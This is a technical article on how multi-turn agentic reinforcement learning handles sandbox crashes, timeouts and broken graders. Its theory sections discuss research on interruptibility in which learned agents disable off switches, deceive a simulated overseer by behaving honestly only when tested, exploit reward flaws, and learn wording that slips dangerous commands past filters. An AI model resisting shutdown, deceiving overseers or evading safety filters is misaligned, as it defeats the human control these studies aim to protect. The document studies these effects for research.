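# Tool failures, sandbox timeouts and environment errors in multi-turn agentic reinforcement learning

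## How multi-turn agents are trained and what can fail during an episode

Multi-turn agentic reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks that take many steps, such as repairing a bug in a software repository. The model writes a command, a computer runs it, and the model receives the output as text before writing its next command. At the end, a program checks whether the task is done, and training makes the behaviour that led to success more likely. One complete attempt at a task is called an episode, or rollout. The commands usually run in a sandbox, an isolated container or virtual machine that exists only for that attempt. The harness is the software that passes the model's commands to the sandbox and returns the results.

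Every part of this machinery can break. Containers fail to start, commands hang, time runs out, and the program that checks the result crashes. The damaged episodes reach the learning algorithm along with the sound ones, and the people running the training must decide whether to count them as failures, discard them or run them again. That choice depends on whether these errors are part of the environment the agent should learn to work in, or outside interruptions that learning should ignore. To decide, they need to know fairly exactly what the algorithm learns from and where in an episode things go wrong.

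### From one answer to a chain of tool calls

In reinforcement learning, a state is the situation at a given moment, and an action is what the decision-maker does in that state. The transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A reward is a number that scores the outcome. These four elements form a Markov decision process (MDP) if the next state depends only on the current state and action. The policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model, and it is the part that training changes.

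Suppose first that the model only has to answer a question. In the token-level MDP each token (a word or a piece of one) is an action, and the state is the text so far. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-R1*, write the transition rule for this case in a form that amounts to:

P(s′ | s, a) = 1 if s′ is s with a added at the end, and 0 otherwise.

The model picks each token at random, but the process is otherwise deterministic: each choice leads to only one possible text, and nothing outside the model affects it. We can therefore treat the whole response as a single action. As Hu, Fu and colleagues note in *SeeUPO* (2026), this makes the problem a contextual bandit, in which the model receives a prompt, gives one response and gets one reward, and the episode ends.

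A tool call ends this simplicity, because something other than the model now writes part of the text. *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a compact notation for the two alternating draws:

aₜ ~ π(· | hₜ), then oₜ₊₁ ~ P(· | hₜ, aₜ).

Here hₜ is the history up to turn t, which consists of the task and all earlier actions and observations. The policy π produces the action, and the environment returns the observation. P covers file contents and test results, but also whether the network was up and whether the machine had enough memory. The same command can therefore return a test log one time and a connection error the next.

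Some papers define the transition as deterministic. In *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (2026), the next state is the old history plus the action and the observation. This is mostly a difference in notation, since any randomness has already affected the observation before it is appended. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes the stronger assumption that the environment's own state changes deterministically. That is reasonable for its running example, a text adventure, but not for a container on a crowded cluster. *Let It Flow* (2025), which describes a training system for coding agents, accordingly includes the random responses of external tools in the transition rule.

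Training also requires choosing how large an action is. If each token is an action, the state grows by one token at a time within a response and then by a whole block when a tool's output arrives, as *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out. If an action is a complete response up to and including the tool call, each action gets exactly one reply. *CAPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) favours the second definition because the environment changes only after a complete action. The older *ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) uses both, nesting a token-level MDP inside one whose actions are whole utterances. In its example of a shopping agent, "search[queen-sized bed, black]" is one action at the upper level and a series of token actions at the lower.

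The step-level description is more convenient for faults, because a tool crash or timeout arrives as the reply to a complete command, not to any one token in it. The token-level description is also used because the training loss is computed over tokens.

### How a group of attempts becomes a training signal

The usual training methods are policy gradients. The system samples episodes from the current model, works out which went better than expected, and adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in those episodes more probable. In symbols the gradient is

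∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ) · Â ],

where J is the expected reward and Â, the advantage, measures how much better than expected the outcome was. Some methods train a second model, the critic, to supply the expectation. A popular alternative, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), dispenses with the critic and lets the model attempt the same task several times, so that each attempt has its siblings for a yardstick.

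Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, used this group-relative advantage to train an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters on software repairs, with eight episodes per task. For episode i with reward rᵢ the formula is

Âᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Take a group in which three episodes pass the tests (reward 1) and five fail (reward 0). The mean is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, dividing by eight, is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each passing episode gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, which is about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The eight advantages add up to zero.

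The training signal doesn't distinguish good steps from bad ones within an episode. Every token the model wrote in a passing episode gets the same +1.29, including those in dead ends, and a sensible first step in a failing episode gets the same −0.77 as the mistake that caused the failure. This is Wang and colleagues' main criticism of GRPO in long tasks. Hu and colleagues add that dividing by the group's spread introduces a bias, and they analyse a version that only subtracts the mean.

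If all eight episodes pass, or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Such groups are common. In one of the runs by Du and colleagues, they made up 44.7% of all groups in the first pass through the tasks and 51.4% in the last. Because each episode is compared with the group's mean, a wrong reward in one also changes the advantages of the other seven. If a crash flips a single result in a group whose results would otherwise have been identical, the advantages are no longer zero and the group affects training.

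### Token masking and its limits

The record of an episode mixes text from the model with text from the tools. Training systems leave the tool text out of the loss, a practice known as token masking. Cheng and colleagues multiply each term of the loss by a mask that is 1 for tokens in the agent's action and 0 for all others. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) describes tool output as tokens that "enter the context but receive no probability".

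This follows from the mathematics. The probability of a whole episode is a product of the policy's terms and the environment's terms, so its logarithm is a sum:

log p(episode) = Σₜ log π(aₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ) + a constant for the choice of task.

The second sum does not contain the model's parameters, so its gradient is zero. Without the mask, training would reward or punish the model for the wording of error messages it did not write.

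The environment still affects training when its tokens are masked, because the expected reward J is an average over episodes and P determines how often each episode occurs. Suppose the agent issues a good test command, the sandbox returns a connection error, and the agent gives up and submits an unfinished patch, which fails. The mask removes the error message from the loss, but everything the agent wrote, including the good command, still gets the −0.77 from the group above. Masking the whole episode would remove the agent's own tokens from the loss as well.

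*EmbodyAgent* (2026) shows how much masked-out text can affect training. The project trained a vision-language model to control simulated robots by writing code. When code failed, the error traceback stayed in the history, and later turns depended on it. Some episodes passed the final check after many errors and retries, so their positive advantage also reinforced the error-prone code. On held-out tests, the share of episodes with runtime errors had stayed below 5% but later reached 69%. Countermeasures, including cutting off loops of four errors, reduced it to 14%. The diagnosis comes from reading transcripts, but it matches what one would expect from the formula.

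### One coding episode, from sandbox to grade

*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the sandbox service that Amazon runs for this kind of training. The service created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs in two weeks. A task consists of a bug description, a repository at a fixed commit, a container image and a set of tests. A worker process takes the task and requests a sandbox built from the image. The model then alternates between generating text and calling tools, and the sandbox keeps files and running processes between calls. When the agent stops, the trainer extracts its changes as a patch and applies them in a second sandbox from the same image. The tests run there, and their result becomes the reward.

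Du and colleagues timed 3,699 episodes, which lasted 920 seconds on average, and the agent's own work took 91% of that time. Setting up a sandbox took 7.7 seconds at the median but 275 seconds at the 99th percentile, and verification took 4.1 seconds at the median but 929 at the 99th percentile. Because some episodes take so much longer than the median, any time limit on a stage will stop some that were slow but otherwise fine. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues (2026), who work for the sandbox vendor Daytona, found in *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that start-up took up to 110 times longer on the slowest of four kinds of infrastructure than on the fastest, so a limit that is generous on one kind would be far too short on another.

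The table follows an episode from start to finish and lists the faults that can occur. A fault is any event that stops a tool, a sandbox, an episode or its grading from working as intended. The entries describe a typical setup, but harnesses differ.

| Fault | What the agent sees | What happens to the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Failed start-up | Nothing | It never begins |
| Error message from a tool | The message, as an observation | It continues |
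| Empty or false tool result | Output that may look normal | It continues |
| Tool timeout | Usually a timeout notice | It continues, with less time left |
| Killed sandbox | A connection error, or nothing | It usually ends |
| Episode time limit | Nothing | It ends |
| Exhausted step or context budget | Nothing, unless the harness reports the budget | It ends, often with work that a grader can still score |
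| Broken grader | Nothing | It is already over; the reward is missing or wrong |

Start-up failures often cluster in time. In one of Amazon's production campaigns, Yan and colleagues counted 40,039 sandbox failures in about 453,000 attempts. All but 205 were errors at creation, and in the sampled logs these happened because a service that has to approve each new container was unreachable. Such an outage can look as if the model has collapsed to someone who watches only the reward curve. Du and colleagues saw validation reward fall from 0.556 to 0.150 in a run where a fault in task setup let only 60 of 172 episodes reach verification.

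Agents often receive error messages during an episode, and most of these messages contain information they need. *SpatialClaw* (2026), an agent that solves spatial problems by writing code, receives every exception in its next observation so that it can revise the code. Timeouts are reported the same way, after the system has cleared and restored the agent's workspace. A hung command also delays the episode. In an older version of Amazon's tool software, a shell command with a missing end marker waited 300 seconds before it returned an error code. A syntax check now rejects the same command in about four milliseconds.

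Tool results that are wrong but look normal are worse than visible errors. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a fault that, in the worst cases, left the observations of about 40 subsequent steps empty. Repairs to the training environment cut the rate of faulty sandbox feedback from roughly 16% to below 2%, and training collapses became about ten times rarer, though that before-and-after comparison covers many changes at once. At Amazon, the earlier software could report a failed command as a success when the status message arrived in two pieces, which gave the agent no reason to check its work. Yan and colleagues reproduced this error in all 200 attempts under conditions designed to trigger it, but their records do not show how often it happened in production.

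A sandbox can fail because of a process running inside it or because of the infrastructure that hosts it. In a test, a command that printed endlessly reached a two-gigabyte memory limit in under ten seconds, and the system killed the process that served the agent's commands. In the campaign above, one sandbox failed because the cluster evicted it.

Time, turn and token limits end many of the remaining episodes. A sample task file from Du and colleagues gives the agent 3,000 seconds, and the 99th percentile of agent working time in their measurements was 2,801 seconds. Turn and token budgets count the agent's own output instead of time. In validation tests during one run, the share of attempts that used up their budget repeating a pattern without making progress rose from 1.6% to 5.4%.

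Grading comes last, when the agent can no longer react. *Multi-Harness Reinforcement Learning for Coding Agents* (2026) reports graders that crashed because they required one particular text encoding. One of Amazon's graders cut off tests after 300 seconds because a setting was missing. A more worrying problem is a grader that runs without raising an error but gives the wrong answer. Yan and colleagues graded 500 reference patches, which should all pass, under varying conditions. The verdict changed for 15 of them, including 11 when the sandbox had no outbound network access. Some errors also favour the agent, as when the official tests for two tasks accepted an empty patch.

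### Faults from outside and faults of the agent's making

A fault is exogenous if its probability does not depend on what the agent does, and policy-caused if the agent's own actions make it more likely. The evicted sandbox was an exogenous fault and the endless printout was a policy-caused one, although the agent lost the machine it was working on in both cases.

It is therefore hard to tell from a fault's name whether the agent caused it. *ClawGym II* (2026), a training system that runs agents on remote sandboxes, lists execution timeouts with lost connections and platform errors as unavoidable and "unrelated to the policy model itself". That is plausible for a lost connection, but a timeout may come from a slow disk or equally from the agent writing an infinite loop or choosing to run the full test suite twenty times. A fault in the surrounding software can also look like a model failure.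 In one run by Du and colleagues, all 1,024 episodes stopped after a single turn because a parser could not read the model's tool calls, though the result might have suggested that the model had forgotten how to make them.

The harness also affects which failures occur and how often. Du and colleagues excluded between 2.4% and 7.1% of episodes from training because of infrastructure failures, depending on which of three harnesses the agent used. Time limits were the most common cause under one harness and failed setups under another, although the sandbox system was the same.

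A fault can be exogenous at each tool call but not over an episode, because the agent affects how many calls it makes. In one of the runs by Du and colleagues, the average episode grew from 46.6 turns to 83.1 during training. If each turn makes one call, and each call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing for reasons unrelated to the agent, the probability of at least one fault rises from about 4.6% in an episode of 47 calls (1 − 0.999⁴⁷) to about 8.0% in one of 83. The agent could lower that probability by making fewer calls.

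## Theory: environment dynamics or interruption

Whether training pushes an agent towards fewer tool calls depends on how faults enter the expected reward. This follows fairly directly from the policy gradient derivation.

### What the gradient leaves out and what it keeps

The probability of an episode τ is the product of the probabilities of everything that happened in it:

p_θ(τ) = ρ(h₀) · Πₜ π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) · P(oₜ₊₁ | hₜ, aₜ).

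Here ρ is the probability of drawing the task and θ stands for the model's parameters. The expected reward adds up the reward R of every possible episode, weighted by its probability:

J(θ) = Σ_τ p_θ(τ) R(τ).

Training needs the derivative of J with respect to θ. The derivative of log x is 1/x, so we can replace ∇p_θ(τ) with p_θ(τ) ∇log p_θ(τ), and the derivative becomes an average over episodes again. As with token masking, only the policy's terms in the logarithm depend on θ, so the others drop out:

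∇J(θ) = E_{τ∼p_θ}[ R(τ) Σₜ ∇log π_θ(aₜ | hₜ) ].

OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, goes through these steps for reinforcement learning in general. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) gives the same formula for agents that work through a shell.

P still affects the average through the episodes that are sampled. In *TreeHCA* (2026), which trains search agents, the distribution of episodes "includes both policy decisions and environment responses". Training therefore doesn't require knowing how often sandboxes crash. Crashes occur in the sampled episodes at their natural rate and lower the average reward of the actions that tend to precede them.

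Take an agent that has written a patch and can either run the full test suite before submitting or submit at once. With the tests it ends up with a correct patch 90% of the time, and without them 70%. Suppose that running the suite also kills the sandbox in a fraction f of episodes, and that a killed episode scores zero. If the agent runs the suite with probability p, the expected reward is

J = p · 0.9(1 − f) + (1 − p) · 0.7,

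and its derivative with respect to p is 0.2 − 0.9f. As long as f is below about 22%, training makes testing more common. Above that, training teaches the agent to skip the tests. At f = 0.3, for instance, testing earns 0.63 on average and skipping earns 0.7. The model needn't know why sandboxes die, or even see an error message, for this to happen.

If the same crashes affect both choices equally, the derivative is 0.2(1 − f), which is smaller but has the same sign. So policy gradient training teaches the policy to avoid any fault that it can influence and that lowers the reward. Faults it can't influence only weaken the signal. The incentive to avoid faults can also be very small. If each tool call has a one-in-a-thousand chance of ruining an episode that would otherwise succeed half the time, an extra call lowers expected reward by about 0.0005, and almost any useful call raises it by more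 than that.

This describes the average gradient. A real update comes from a limited batch, and it spreads one number over a whole episode. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) examines the consequences in a multi-turn form of GRPO, using a three-billion-parameter model that solves mathematics problems with a code tool. For a group with both correct and incorrect episodes, the advantages on all tool-call tokens add up to a quantity proportional to

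m⁺ − m⁻,

where m⁺ and m⁻ are the average numbers of tool-call tokens per turn in correct and incorrect episodes. The total is negative whenever the incorrect episodes contain more tool text per turn, even if most episodes are correct. Execution errors contribute to the problem because the model tends to try again after one, and such retries are more common in episodes that end badly. A retry that works then gets the same negative advantage as the call that failed.

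A negative total doesn't necessarily make tool calls rarer, because the change in their probability also depends on what else the model might have written. In this experiment, the model kept using the tool at roughly the same rate while a shrinking share of its calls ran successfully. This is evidence that the calls got worse, but not yet that the model was avoiding the tool.

### Interruptions as a change of policy

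AI safety researchers met the same problem in a setting where a person interrupts the agent by pressing a stop button. The standard account is Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). It gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, for a reward of zero. Ignoring how long a trip takes, going out is now worth 0.5 on average, so the robot learns to stay in and sort, although its designers wanted it to fetch boxes. Orseau and Armstrong attribute this to the robot treating the interventions as part of its task, when they should count as "external to the task".

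Their remedy leaves the robot's observations alone. An interruption instead replaces its policy for a while:

INT(π)(a | h) = λI(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − λI(h)) · π(a | h).

The function I(h) indicates whether the history h calls for an interruption, and π_INT is the behaviour imposed on the agent, such as standing still. λ caps the probability that the interruption takes effect. It must stay below 1 during learning, or the agent might never explore what lies beyond the interruption, but it may approach 1 in the long run. Orseau and Armstrong treat I and λ as parts of the agent, not of the environment. They call an agent safely interruptible if, however often people have interrupted it, it eventually acts as though it will never be interrupted again.

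The policy that maximizes reward under interruptions can fail this test, as an example in their paper shows. Future rewards are discounted by half at each step. Action *a* gives a reward of 1 per step but leads to a state where an operator can intervene, whereas action *b* gives 0.9 and keeps the agent away from that state. Without interruptions, *a* is worth 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 and *b* is worth 1.8. If interruptions take effect at least half the time, the value of *a* falls below 1.75, so the agent always chooses *b* from then on and can no longer be interrupted.

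Whether an algorithm has this problem depends on how it estimates future reward. Two classic algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, both keep a table Q(s, a) of the total reward to expect after action a in state s. After each step they move the entry towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. Q-learning values the next state by its best action, whatever the agent does there. Sarsa uses the action the agent takes, so if an operator forces the robot to stand still, the lost reward lowers the entry. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, but becomes so if its update uses an action drawn from the uninterrupted policy. They leave open whether policy-search methods, which include policy gradients, can also be made safely interruptible.

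### Modified-Action MDPs

Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, put this in a more general form. Their Modified-Action Markov decision process (MAMDP) is an ordinary MDP with one more ingredient, the action-selection function

P_A(a | π, s),

which gives the probability that action a is executed in state s when the agent has policy π. In an ordinary MDP this is simply π(a | s). In a MAMDP it can be anything, including an operator's override, a filter on forbidden actions or a damaged motor. Since P_A may depend on the whole policy, it also covers a supervisor who inspects the agent's behaviour in one situation before allowing it to act in another. Langlois and Everitt call π the virtual policy and the resulting behaviour the empirical policy.

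An agent that loses reward through modification can respond in two ways. It can steer the world towards states where the modification doesn't occur, for instance by disabling an off switch. Langlois and Everitt call this tendency an adversarial state incentive. The agent can also change its policy to avoid triggering the modification in the present state, for instance by looking harmless to an overseer. They call this tendency an adversarial policy incentive.

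Which incentives arise depends on the objective that the learning algorithm pursues. Reward maximization picks the policy with the highest total reward in the world as it is, modifications included. The other objectives build up values step by step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ E[Q(s′, a′)],

where γ discounts the future and s′ is the next state. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value. These objectives differ only in the next action a′ that they assume. Bellman optimality takes the best available one. The virtual policy value draws a′ from the agent's policy π, as if nothing could modify it, and the empirical policy value draws it from P_A, as it really happens. In an ordinary MDP all of them lead to the same optimal behaviour, but in a MAMDP they come apart.

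| Objective | Algorithm in the experiments | Incentive to avoid modification |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximization | Evolution strategies | Through the state and through the policy |
| Bellman optimality | Q-learning | None |
| Virtual policy value | Virtual Sarsa | None |
| Empirical policy value | Empirical Sarsa | Through the state only |

The equations for Bellman optimality and the virtual policy value don't include P_A, the term for action modifications, so their solution is the optimal policy for the environment without modifications. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but chooses its present action as if it were sure to be executed unchanged. Its equations may also have no solution.

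### The off switch, the whisky and the simulated overseer

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in three small environments. Two were adapted from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), a set of simple tests in which an agent moves around a grid. In the off-switch environment, the agent has to go through a corridor to reach its goal, and halfway along there is a 50% chance that it gets stuck until the episode ends. The agent can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. Leike and colleagues want an agent that leaves the button alone and will "neither seek nor avoid interruptions".

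In the whisky environment, a bottle lies on the direct route to the goal. Drinking it gives a small reward, but at each later step a random action has a 90% chance of replacing the agent's own, and it usually leads away from the goal. Here the sensible agent takes this modification into account and walks around the bottle.

Langlois and Everitt designed the third environment themselves. An agent chooses whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, but 10% of the time it ends up in the other. In simulation, completing the task honestly earns a reward of 0 and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1. In reality, the same actions earn 2 and 3. Before the agent acts in reality, a supervisor runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor makes the agent abort, which carries a penalty of 3.

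| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? | Choice under the simulated overseer | Average reward there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes | Reality; exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes | Reality; exploits in both | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No | Simulation; exploits in both | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Yes | No | Reality; exploits there, behaves honestly in simulation | 2.7 |

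The average rewards follow from the payoffs and the 10% chance of landing in the wrong place. In the overseer environment, all 100 training runs of each algorithm produced the same policy. In the off-switch environment, however, individual runs of virtual Sarsa fluctuated between strategies, perhaps because of a fixed learning rate.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa kept trying to exploit the reward flaw in reality, although the supervisor stopped them every time. Evolution strategies, which repeatedly vary a policy and keep what scores well, found the policy that deceives the supervisor. Langlois and Everitt arguably prefer the low-scoring agents, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, because those agents' behaviour makes the flaw obvious.

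No algorithm handled both the switch and the whisky correctly, because those that ignored the interruption also ignored the drunkenness. The results also contradict Leike and colleagues' explanation that the algorithms differ because some are on-policy, meaning that they learn about the policy they are following, and others are off-policy, like Q-learning. That explanation implies that policy gradients, like Sarsa, are not safely interruptible. But virtual Sarsa is on-policy and ends up behaving like Q-learning, while empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies, which are also on-policy, behave differently from each other under the overseer. An algorithm's behavior depends instead on the assumption about modified actions built into its objective.

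### The action in a training log

Applying this to tool faults depends on what the training system records as the action, which for language models is the text the model wrote. In *SAPO* (2026), for example, the action is a whole response containing reasoning and a command, and only the command goes to the environment. If the sandbox fails before the command runs, the log still contains the same response, followed by an error message or nothing.

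Suppose that the machinery turns a command a into a′, which may be no command at all, with probability K(a′ | h, a). We can then define a new transition rule for the commands as written:

P̃(o | h, a) = Σ_{a′} K(a′ | h, a) · P(o | h, a′).

Like P, P̃ doesn't contain the model's parameters, so the derivation of the policy gradient is unchanged and gives the gradient of the reward that agents earn in the world with the faults. Formally, then, a crash is a state transition. The usual methods for training language-model agents score whole episodes by the reward they received, so the MAMDP analysis classifies them as reward maximization. Leike and colleagues were right about policy gradients in this case, but not because the methods are on-policy.

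The argument holds only if the fault depends on nothing but the history and the command. It doesn't apply to a supervisor who tests the model elsewhere and then restricts it, because the restriction depends on the whole policy and P_A therefore contains θ. Langlois and Everitt ran one experiment of this kind with REINFORCE, the original policy-gradient algorithm. The agent chose among three options worth 1, 0 and −1, and the environment favoured whichever options the agent's policy made unlikely. REINFORCE ended with an average of −0.54, slightly worse than Q-learning's −0.46 and far below the 0.55 of evolution strategies. They left the general behaviour of REINFORCE to later work, so the claim that policy gradients learn to avoid tool faults rests on the derivation rather than on their experiments.

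### The same crash as noise in the reward

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, describes single-turn training as a bandit problem. That description has no step between the response and the end of the episode at which a crash could occur. Suppose a model writes a complete program, which the harness runs once and grades. If the program is correct but the sandbox fails, the learning algorithm receives a reward of zero instead of one, so the crash appears only as noise in the reward.

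The word "noise" makes this seem more harmless than it is. If program y for prompt x deserves the reward r(x, y) and a fault turns the reward into zero with probability f(x, y), the average reward is

r̄(x, y) = (1 − f(x, y)) · r(x, y),

and the policy gradient follows this average. Let two programs both be correct, but let the more thorough one run into the time limit 20% of the time because the machines are busy. They are worth 1 and 0.8, so training favours the quick one. This is the same pressure as in the test-suite example. Only a fault rate that is the same for all responses to a prompt leaves their ranking intact.

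The two descriptions differ in whether the policy can react to an error. In a multi-turn episode, the error message becomes part of the history, and the policy can learn to retry or to check what survived the failure. A model that gives only one answer can only learn to write answers that are less likely to fail. The same is true of an agent whose grader crashes after the agent has finished.

### Faults that will recur in deployment

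A fault should most clearly be treated as part of the environment when it will also occur on users' machines. Networks drop connections everywhere, and an agent that fills the memory will lose its sandbox wherever it runs. Like the agent that drinks the whisky, an agent whose training ignores such events would keep issuing the command that fills the memory, because it assumes the command will work. Langlois and Everitt make the same point about self-damage, which an agent ought to recognise and avoid.

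But the agent's behavior also depends on how often a fault occurs, so it can learn the wrong lesson from a fault that is part of the real environment if the training cluster produces it too often. Suppose that in the test-suite example, the suite kills the sandbox in 30% of training episodes but only 1% of deployed ones. The agent learns in training to skip the tests and succeed 70% of the time, although running them would have given it an 89% success rate after deployment. This mismatch affects whether the agent should risk an error more than how it should respond to an error message, since a sensible retry is useful at either rate.

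### Faults peculiar to the training cluster

The outage of Amazon's approval service, which stopped sandboxes from starting, is like the rain in the warehouse example. It has nothing to do with the tasks, and no user of the finished agent will encounter it. Agents should learn how the environment works without learning when interruptions come, which is the goal El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues set in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

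Classing a fault as an interruption leaves open how to ignore it. Deleting the affected episodes can bias the agent's value estimates, as the short note *Removing interrupted histories doesn't debias* shows. In its example, action b is worth γ/2 and action a only γ/3, because a sometimes leads to a poor state. If an interruption always occurs in that state and the designers delete those episodes, only the good outcomes of a remain in the data, and its estimated value rises to 2γ/3. The agent then prefers a and is interrupted more often than before.

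El Mhamdi and colleagues work out when deletion is safe. They study several agents learning side by side, such as two self-driving cars on a narrow road whose passengers sometimes brake, and they remove every step at which someone intervened. This leaves the probabilities of the remaining outcomes correct if, once we know the state and the action, the interruption carries no further information about the outcome:

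P(interruption | s, a, outcome) = P(interruption | s, a).

An approval service that fails at random satisfies this condition. A time limit usually doesn't, because it cuts off slow runs, in which the agent may well have been stuck. The lemma also concerns single steps in a table-based learner. Deleting a whole language-model episode also removes everything the agent did before the fault, so long episodes are deleted more often than short ones even if faults occur at random on each call.

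### Deliberate stops by people

A user may halt an agent that is about to delete the wrong files, and an operator may shut down a job. These stops will certainly occur in deployment. If recurrence in deployment were the only test, they would count as environment dynamics and the agent would learn to prevent them. They are excluded because people want to keep control of the agent, however often they stop it.

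A filter that blocks dangerous commands raises the same issue. If a blocked command leads to a lower reward, the agent gains from any wording that gets the command past the filter. Langlois and Everitt cite an experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which an agent learned to produce adversarial examples that defeated a learned filter.

However, an agent that is indifferent to stops doesn't learn from them that its behaviour was bad, just as Q-learning kept exploiting the flaw while the supervisor repeatedly stopped it. If the designers want the agent to give up the dangerous command, they have to lower the reward for the command itself.

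Orseau and Armstrong think that stops announced in advance may need a completely different solution from other interruptions. Their example is a robot that its operators switch off at two o'clock every night. It shouldn't resist, but it should put down what it is carrying beforehand. Similarly, a coding agent with a known time limit should save its work and submit in time, and it can't learn to do so if training ignores everything connected with the limit.

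### Why the choice falls to the designer

We cannot tell from the data whether a fault is part of the environment's dynamics or an interruption, because both descriptions fit the same episodes. We can write the world as a transition rule P together with a mechanism K that sometimes replaces commands, or as a single rule P̃ in which every command goes through and some have bad results by chance. Both give every possible log the same probability. Assuming that the environment is deterministic, as *AgentGym-RL* (2025) does in its definitions, doesn't settle the question either, since a seemingly random crash still fits if the hidden state includes the time at which each machine will fail.

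Langlois and Everitt reach the same conclusion from their experiments. An algorithm can both leave the off switch alone and avoid the whisky, but only if the designer decides which intervention counts as a modified action and which as a state transition. For the whisky, the designer would only need to record the action that the agent chose before drunkenness changed it. Q-learning would then treat the effect of drunkenness as part of the environment's dynamics and avoid the whisky.

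The two descriptions fit the same data, but they suggest different goals. Let F be the set of faults that the agent should ignore. The designer wants a policy with a high value of

J_F(π) = the expected reward of π in a world where the faults in F do not happen.

When F is empty, the ordinary policy gradient increases this reward. A system that logs the model's text and gives every crashed episode a zero therefore treats all its faults as dynamics, whether or not anyone intended that. Any other choice of F describes an environment that the training runs don't fully sample, so the trainer has to repair the data, for example by rerunning episodes or by bootstrapping, which fills in a learned estimate of the lost reward.

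The choice of F depends on facts outside the log, such as where the agent will run and who must be able to stop it. For example, if an overloaded disk causes a timeout, a team that will deploy its agent on that disk has reason to leave the timeout out of F, while a team that will deploy on faster machines has reason to include it.

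## Theory: what each way of handling a failed episode rewards

A fault usually leaves an episode without a valid reward, and the training code can handle this in several ways. It can score the episode as a failure, with zero or a negative number. It can also keep the episode out of the loss. If it first counts the episode as a zero in the group's statistics and then removes its tokens, the zero still lowers the mean it compares the other attempts with. If it drops the episode before scoring, the group shrinks to the attempts that finished. The code can also rerun the attempt until one finishes. These choices produce policies that behave quite differently towards faults.

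### Four rules applied to one group

Suppose the model attempts a task eight times. Three attempts pass (reward 1), three fail (reward 0) and faults destroy the other two. The table gives the advantage of each kind of attempt, computed as its reward minus the group's mean reward, without the usual division by the standard deviation.

| Rule | Group mean | Pass | Fail | Fault | Fault minus fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
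| Score faults −0.5 | 0.25 | +0.75 | −0.25 | −0.75 | −0.5 |
| Score faults zero | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | −0.375 | 0 |
| Score zero, then mask | 0.375 | +0.625 | −0.375 | 0 | +0.375 |
| Drop before scoring | 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |

An episode left out of the loss doesn't update the model, just as if its advantage were zero. Ordinary failures have a negative advantage, so under the last two rules an attempt that is bound to fail is penalized less if it crashes first. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports that DeepSWE, another project that trains coding agents, scores episodes zero and then masks them when they hit a time, turn or context limit.

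### One formula for all the rules

We can derive a formula that covers all of these rules from the policy gradient alone. Let C be 1 if an episode completes with a valid grade and 0 if a fault destroys it, and let R be the reward of a completed episode. Two averages then describe how a policy does on a task:

D = E[C] and N = E[C · R].

D is the probability that an episode completes. N is the expected reward when faulted episodes contribute zero, and N/D is the average reward of the completed episodes. Let S = Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | hₜ), summed over everything the agent wrote in the episode. The step that produced the policy gradient, replacing ∇p with p ∇log p, now gives

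E[C · S] = ∇D and E[C · R · S] = ∇N.

A trainer that drops faulted episodes before scoring uses only the completed ones and subtracts their mean, N/D. Its expected update is

E[C · (R − N/D) · S] = ∇N − (N/D) · ∇D.

If it scores the faults as zero and then masks them, it subtracts the lower mean N instead and gets ∇N − N · ∇D. If it leaves the zeros in the loss, the baseline has no effect on average because E[S] = 0, and only ∇N remains. A score of −c for each fault adds c · ∇D, since a higher completion rate now saves penalties. Every update therefore has the form

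∇N − b · ∇D,

where b is the last column of the table above, that is, how much better a fault is than an ordinary failure with reward zero. We can think of b as the price the trainer pays for a faulted episode.

| Rule | b | What the update increases | Predicted attitude to faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score −c | −c | N + cD | Avoids them even where they cost no success |
| Score zero | 0 | N | Avoids them where they cost success |
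| Score zero, then mask | N | N · e^(−D) | Prefers them to a likely failure |
| Drop before scoring | N/D | N/D | The same, more strongly |
| Restart until completion | N/D | N/D | The same |

The entries in the third column hold for a single task and follow by differentiation. For example, the gradient of N/D is (∇N − (N/D)∇D)/D, which has the same direction as the update for dropping. The expression N · e^(−D) has no natural meaning, but it shows that masking after scoring rewards the policy for completing fewer episodes.

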